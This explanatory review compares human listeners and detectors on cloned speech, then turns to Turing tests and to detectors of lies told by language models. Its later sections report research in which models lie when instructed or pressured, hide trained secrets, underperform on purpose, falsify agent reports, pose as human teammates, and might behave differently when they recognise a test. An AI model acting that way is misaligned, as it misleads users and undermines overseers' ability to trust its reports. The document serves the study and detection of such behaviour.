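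The listeners' and detectors' verdicts were both wrong on 214 clips. About 160 would be expected if their errors were independent, so people and detectors share some weaknesses. Breathing may be one of them. Listeners cited signs of life, such as breaths and mouth noises, as a reason about twice as often for fakes the detectors also missed (8.5%) as for fakes the detectors caught (4%).

Sun and colleagues contrast this study with the 2021 game, in which people and detectors did poorly on similar attacks. The findings are compatible, because people and detectors can both do poorly on the same attack but misjudge different clips from it.

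### Why a crowd can beat its members

Mai and colleagues averaged their listeners' confidence-weighted answers to each clip. Among listeners who had heard no examples of fakes beforehand, this raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.74 for individuals to 0.96 for the crowd. A detector trained on the same speakers and synthesis system scored 1.00.

Averaging listeners' judgments works because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If one listener mistakes a pause for a sign of AI speech and another is distracted, the rest can outvote them. But if a fake contains a breath that convinces nearly everyone the speech is real, adding listeners makes the wrong verdict more certain.

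Suppose listeners are right 70% of the time on average. In the middle column below, they have the same 70% chance of being right on every clip and make their mistakes independently. In the last column, one clip in five contains a misleading cue. Listeners are right 30% of the time on those clips and 80% on the others.

| Listeners voting | No shared cue | Misleading cue in one clip in five |
|---|---|---|
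| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

With the misleading cue, the majority vote's accuracy can never go much above 80%. On the misleading clips, accuracy falls from 30% for one listener to 2% for a majority vote of 25.

Real crowds show some of this effect. In Warren and colleagues' study, having three people vote raised accuracy on the ASVspoof clips from 71% to 76%, whereas independent errors would have raised it to 80%. In Mai and colleagues' study, averaging roughly a dozen or more answers helped about as much as averaging those of seven fully independent listeners would have. Their fakes came from one synthesis system imitating one woman in each language, so the result may not apply to voices with other misleading cues.

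### Are the comparisons fair?

A detector can process thousands of labelled examples before a test, while most listeners get none. The studies also gave listeners different kinds of help:

| Study | Detectors' training data | Conditions for listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Same collection, mostly other attacks | Could replay clips |
| Müller and colleagues | Same collection | Could replay clips, feedback each round |
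| Müller and Choong | Public and internal data | Could replay clips, feedback each round |
| Mai and colleagues | Same speakers and system, or other collections | Could replay clips, five example fakes for half |
| Warren and colleagues | Same collection | Headphones required, no feedback |

Whether detectors outperform listeners can depend on the detectors' training data. When Mai and colleagues used detectors trained on other collections, the area under the curve fell from 1.00 to 0.25. That is worse than guessing, and much worse than the 0.74 scored by listeners who also had no practice with those voices. A bank's situation falls between these two tests, because its detector will have been trained on speech from some of the synthesis systems that callers use but not others.

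The choice of detectors also affects the comparison. Three of the four designs in Warren and colleagues' study were older baselines, and averaging them with a stronger detector built on XLS-R doesn't show how well the best one performed. Müller and Choong used a modern detector but couldn't control the players' equipment, so some people may have listened through poor loudspeakers. Wang and colleagues left replay attacks out of their listening test because differences between headphones could have affected the results.

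Listeners also had little context and usually didn't know the speaker. FakeAVCeleb is a partial exception because it contains celebrities' voices. It was also the only collection on which Warren and colleagues' listeners beat the detectors. Familiarity with the voices may have helped, but all the fake audio came from one cloning tool, whose output may have been easy to recognize as fake.

### When people see the detector's verdict

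People and detectors can also work together. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this with video in two studies with 15,016 participants. People and the leading detector were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. Participants who saw the detector's prediction did better than either people or the detector alone, although wrong predictions often made them less accurate.

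*PITCH* reports a similar experiment with speech. In most of the recordings, callers were attempting one of its audio challenges, such as whispering or talking over music. Ninety-one people each judged a share of the recordings. After each judgment, they saw the detector's verdict and could change their answer. They knew the detector was right 87.7% of the time.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
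| People alone | 72.6% |
| People who had seen the verdict | 79.4% |
| Detector overruled people when more confident | 84.5% |
| Detector alone | 87.7% |

When people were wrong and the detector was right, they corrected themselves 45.4% of the time (781 of 1,720 cases). When they were right and the detector was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 29.8% of the time (216 of 726). Explaining the detector's verdict did not significantly change how often people corrected their mistakes.

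The detector was most accurate by itself, although the paper describes its partnership with people as a synergy. Keeping people involved might still be worthwhile, since they can consider things a detector can't and take responsibility for the decision.

Signal detection theory explains why the two experiments came out differently. If two observers make independent errors, optimally weighting their evidence gives a combined sensitivity of √(d′₁² + d′₂²). Two observers who each have a d′ of 1.5 reach about 2.1 together, which cuts the EER from 23% to 14%. But adding a listener with a d′ of 0.92 to a detector with a d′ of 3.3 lowers the EER only from 5% to about 4.3%. In practice, people give their own impressions too much weight, and the combination can easily be worse than the detector alone.

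Wrong verdicts would also be much more common at a bank than in these experiments. In the earlier example of 100,000 calls, the detector correctly flagged 95 fakes and wrongly flagged 4,995 genuine calls. Suppose the staff believed every caller at first, then changed their minds about flagged calls as often as the people in the PITCH experiment did. They would catch about 43 fakes and doubt about 1,490 genuine customers. Warren and colleagues warn that staff might instead get so many false alarms that they start ignoring them.

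### What "detectors beat humans" means

The claim that detectors outperform listeners is well supported for short clips of strangers when the recordings resemble a detector's training data. With other recordings, it can depend on whether the task is to rank clips or to label each one real or fake. The detector that Zhou and Wang tested on In-the-Wild had an EER of 11.2%, or a d′ of about 2.4, far above the players' 0.92. But at a threshold set on older data, its half total error rate was 39.5%, against 32.4% for the 2026 players. The recordings differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show how a detector could separate real from fake much better than people do and still label clips less accurately.

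A detector that beats strangers at spotting cloned speech may not beat a father who knows his daughter's voice and can ask the caller something only she would know. To find out, researchers would have to test people on live calls from relatives and from clones of their relatives' voices, and run the detector on the same calls.

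## Applying these methods to other forms of AI deception

Someone who gets a live call can question the caller, which gives them more to go on than a voicemail does. Researchers have studied such exchanges mostly in text, by testing whether people can tell an AI system from a person in conversation. Others have built detectors to identify when a language model is lying. Both kinds of research use the same measures as speech research and have similar trouble with thresholds and unfamiliar cases. In lie detection, unlike speech detection, researchers also often can't be sure which of their test replies are lies.

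### What a pass rate leaves out

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes, played by students and online participants. In some games, they used a "persona" prompt to get the model to write like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

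The d′ values in this table come from the formula used earlier for pairs of clips, Φ(d′/√2):

| System | Chosen as the human | Interrogators right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% | −0.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | 1.04 |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators don't pick the real person significantly more than half the time. GPT-4.5 with a persona passed easily, but it was still distinguishable from a person. Its d′ is almost as far from zero as ELIZA's, so interrogators noticed a difference but misread it, probably because they expected an AI system to write more formally.

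A model can also appear to pass a test because the sample is too small. Students picked the real person over LLaMA-3.1 with a persona in 59 of 108 games. The 90% interval for their accuracy runs from about 47% to 62%, which extends beyond the 45% to 55% margin used earlier for equivalence. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a Turing test in Finnish after 36 games, with 17 correct final verdicts, 16 wrong and three undecided. If an undecided verdict counts as half right, the 90% interval for accuracy runs from about 38% to 65%.

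The time limit may matter too. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed it, and only one participant in 37 games mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the person. That model is older than GPT-4.5, so the extra time may not explain the difference. The paper also describes a later experiment by Jones and Bergen with 15-minute games. Online participants facing LLaMA-3.1 with a persona were right 44% of the time, compared with 35% in the five-minute games. The extra ten minutes may have helped, but accuracy stayed below 50%.

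### Separating the text from its reader

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, October 2026) is a signal detection study of the Turing test that used written answers instead of conversations. Each of 3,824 people read a short story about a social situation and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Half the readers had to pick the AI's answer, and the other half had to pick the person's. Nobody had told the models to imitate people, and the researchers used only correct answers, so readers couldn't spot the AI by its mistakes.

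| Who judged | Whose answers | d′ when picking the AI | d′ when picking the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 and people | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | GPT-5 and people | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 and people | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People told GPT-5's answers from human ones better than chance, with about 65% accuracy when looking for the AI and 55% when looking for the person. Both groups saw the same pairs, so the difference must come from how the instructions changed people's reading. GPT-5 was right at least 85% of the time as a judge. Its sensitivity (d′) may be an underestimate, because the researchers calculated it from only eight judgments per pair and task, with a correction that keeps it below 2.56.

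The published d′ values aren't directly comparable with those for single voice clips, because readers see both answers and the paper's formula doesn't adjust for the extra evidence. Adjusting by dividing by √2 gives 0.54 and 0.19 for people judging GPT-5, well below the 0.92 in the 2026 listening game. The criterion here measures whether readers prefer the first or the second answer, so the study can't show how suspicious people are of text in general.

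A simple statistical model that used 12 features of the text, such as punctuation and typing errors, picked out the human answer in 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs, so the answers contained plenty of evidence that readers didn't use. Readers still gave weight to length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers from human ones but no longer distinguished GPT-5's. A pass rate can't show whether readers missed the AI because the evidence wasn't there or because they overlooked it.

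GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and people may do worse with newer models. A persona prompt could also remove some of the evidence, for example by telling the model to make typing errors.

### Teammates who might be AI

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had no reason to expect AI. The 786 participants spent ten minutes in groups of three, working on a shared task over text chat. Some groups included one or two AI agents that had ordinary names and were told never to reveal that they were AI. Afterwards, participants said whether each teammate was human, AI or "not sure".

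Participants judged 31.7% of their AI teammates and 27.6% of their human teammates to be AI, which gives a d′ of 0.12. The 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.26, and a 90% interval would fit roughly within the margin of 0.25 used earlier. This is better evidence that AI and human teammates were nearly indistinguishable than a pass in a small Turing test would be, although the interval may be too narrow if it ignores similarities between judgments from the same group.

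The paper's participants leaned clearly towards not saying "AI", with a criterion c of about 0.54, or 0.37 if the "not sure" answers are left out. In Ivory and colleagues' voice experiment, where people knew that they might hear clones, c was only 0.07. The paper reports only a slight lean towards "human", based on a bias measure, β, of 1.065. But the logarithm of β equals c × d′, so β is always close to 1 when d′ is close to zero, however strongly people lean one way.

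Participants did respond slightly differently to AI teammates, rating them less human than real people (5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale) and trusting them less. Similarly, Lavan and colleagues' listeners found cloned voices more dominant than real ones without identifying them as clones.

A classifier trained on features of the same chats separated AI from human teammates with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.983. In groups with one AI agent, it correctly identified the agent 95% of the time. Yan and colleagues tested it on groups it hadn't seen in training, but the agents in those groups had the same design, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would recognise agents built by someone else.

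Its flags would also be less reliable where AI participants are rare. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.983 corresponds to an equal error rate of about 7%. At the threshold that gives this error rate, only about one flag in eight would identify an actual AI agent in a forum where one participant in 100 is an AI agent.

### How researchers make a model lie

To test a lie detector, researchers need replies that they can label as lies or honest answers. A common definition of a lie is a false statement that the model "believes" to be false. The belief has to be inferred, usually from the model's answers in other situations. There are three main ways to produce such replies:

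- **Instructions.** The researchers tell the model to lie about something it otherwise answers correctly. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built a set of about 5,000 replies to trivia questions this way, using 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying.
- **Pressure.** The model first answers a neutral question, then answers it again when it has some reason to say something else. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings. In one, the model plays chess after a warning that it will be shut down if its rating rises too high.
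- **Training.** The researchers train a model to act on a secret and deny it. One of Cooney and colleagues' models treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender when asked.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains lies that models were prompted to tell and lies they were trained to tell. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses it to train detectors on instructed lies and test them on other kinds, including a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions.

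Many detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Others use only the text. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that asks a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and classifies the model's answers. Its developers trained it on simple lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell, and reported that it also worked on other models and on lies told in other circumstances.

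### Catching lies without too many false alarms

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a detector catches many lies at a low false alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on records of AI agents using software tools. A probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If the scores for the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC that high would suggest catch rates of about 79% and 71%. These false alarm rates are per turn, so false alarms add up over a long task, as they do over a long recording.

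Small mistakes in setting the threshold can change the result. An earlier probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues appeared to catch at least 96% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens (words or pieces of words), although the probe classified each reply by its average score. After they corrected this, the catch rate on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

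Cooney and colleagues then compared detectors on instructed lies and on lies they had trained into models. They set each threshold in advance so that the detector would flag 1% of a standard set of ordinary replies. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is 100% minus the half total error rate. The last column gives the balanced accuracy to expect from the AUC in the third column if the false alarm rate really were 1% and the scores followed bell curves of equal width.

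| Detector | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Expected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.91 | 0.75 | 52% | 54% |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 65% | 54% |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 50% | 51% |

The accuracies of 52% and 50%, which the paper describes as near chance, are about what a strict threshold should produce with these AUCs. The probe on the reply ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times out of four, and a threshold that balanced false alarms against missed lies could have raised its accuracy to about 68%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, however, a detector with an AUC of 0.75 would catch only about 8% of lies. It might help investigators decide which transcripts to read first, but it would miss most lies if they used it as an alarm.

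A lie detector's flags are less reliable when lies are rare. If one reply in 10,000 is a deliberate lie, even a detector that catches 73% of lies and wrongly flags only 1% of honest replies would be right in fewer than one in 100 of its flags. Nobody knows the true rate for any widely used model, and it can't be estimated from a test set. Hopkins and colleagues tested their detectors on equal numbers of lies and honest answers, in settings designed to provoke lying.

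### New kinds of lie

Hopkins and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-3 models to recognise their own lies, using half of the kinds of lie in the collection, and tested them on the other half. On kinds of lie included in training, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Larger models with no special training often did better.

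Detectors mostly worked on new kinds of deception only when these resembled the training examples on the surface. A detector trained on models denying that they could do one task also recognised models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involved pretending to lack an ability. Training on factual lies didn't help detect deception in role-play. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't solve the problem, just as mixing speech collections didn't reliably improve Wang and colleagues' detectors.

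To find out why their detectors did badly on the models that conceal what they "know" about the user's gender, Cooney and colleagues gave the original model the same secret as an instruction instead of training it in. The probe on the reply and the unrelated questions both stayed near 50% balanced accuracy, so they failed on this kind of lie whether it was trained or instructed. The probe on "did you lie?" reached 85%, which suggests that training made the lies harder for it to detect.

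Another language model that read the suspect model's written reasoning did best on trained lies, with 82% balanced accuracy. But the researchers had kept only lies where that reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so the test favored this detector. A fake speech test would have the same bias if it evaluated a click detector using only fake clips that contain an audible click.

Lie detection now has public contests too. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes one from July 2026 in which 19 teams competed on a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench. Given what happened with the ASVspoof 2021 leaderboard, such a contest needs a final test with kinds of lies, and preferably models, that are absent from the leaderboard.

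### When nobody knows the right label

A researcher who generates a voice clip knows that it is synthetic. People may disagree about whether to call speech from a neural codec fake, but they can agree on how it was made. When a language model makes a false statement, the dispute is over what the model "believed" or was trying to do, which researchers have no record of.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the clearly labelled examples they need to evaluate deception detectors. The paper mainly concerns strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. A poker player does this when bluffing, whereas an opossum plays dead by reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be more like the opossum, so success at detecting its behaviour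 may be little evidence that a detector can catch strategic deception.

Role-play is another source of doubt. One benchmark prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

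A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the prompt has changed Gemini's "belief" about its identity, then "I am Qwen" is false but not a lie.

These doubts measurably affect labels. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels after a second model reviewed them with more information. In one part of Liars' Bench, Cooney and colleagues' automated check disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. If the check were right every time, a perfect detector would agree with 66% of the "lie" labels and 87% of the "honest" labels, for a balanced accuracy of 76.5%. In that case, a detector that scored 90% would have learned some of the labelling mistakes.

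Labelling lies more reliably can make the test set less representative. To show that a model is lying, researchers need evidence of its real belief, such as its written reasoning or its behaviour on other tasks, so lies that leave no such evidence never enter the test set. The equivalent in speech research would be testing detectors only on fakes that somebody had already exposed by another method.

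A language model also produces its reply during the test, so it may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A finished audio file stays the same wherever it is played, even if an attacker has adapted the voice clone to a detector, as attackers did for ASVspoof 5. Cooney and colleagues point out that a capable model could tell easily detected lies when it recognises an evaluation and save subtler ones for real use. They know of no study that has tested this directly for lie detectors. Holding out whole families of lies wouldn't solve the problem, because the held-out lies would still come from tests.

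They suggest contests in which one team trains models to evade detection and another tries to catch them. This would test detectors against lies designed to beat them, though the first team would still have to prove that its models were lying. Smith and colleagues see some promise in agents that take actions, since an agent's actions can contradict what it says. If an agent reports that it ran a test and the log shows that it didn't, researchers know the report is false, but they still have to rule out an honest mistake.

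### Ability, tendency and harm

A model can look very different depending on whether a test measures what it can do or what it tends to do. GPT-4.5 passed as the human in 73% of games with a persona prompt and 36% without one. Both figures measure ability, because both prompts told it to convince the interrogator that it was human. They don't measure how often it would pretend to be a person without that instruction. The same is true of the results for Yan and colleagues' agents, which were told to hide their identity.

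A model's tendency to lie depends heavily on the situation. In Hopkins and colleagues' tests, every model lied more than 76% of the time in settings that encouraged it to hide an ability, but less than about 32% of the time in settings that encouraged it to agree with a mistaken user. An average across these settings would mainly reflect how many of each kind the researchers included. To estimate how often a model lies in ordinary use, researchers would need a random sample of ordinary conversations and a reliable way to label them.

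Whether an answer is harmful is a separate question from whether it is deceptive. In one test that Smith and colleagues discuss, a user asks about viruses and says that a correct answer would help him build a biological weapon. A model that deliberately answers wrongly may be deceiving him, but the lie could prevent harm. By contrast, an honest mistake about a medicine could injure someone.

A rough estimate of the harm from AI systems posing as people is the number of conversations multiplied by the share in which a system tries to pass as human, the share of those attempts that succeed, and the average loss per success. Turing tests estimate only the success rate. With a million conversations and a success rate of 73%, a system that tried to pass as human once in 10,000 conversations would fool 73 people, while one that tried in every tenth conversation would fool 73,000. The harm would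 also depend on what those people lost, which could range from nothing to their savings.
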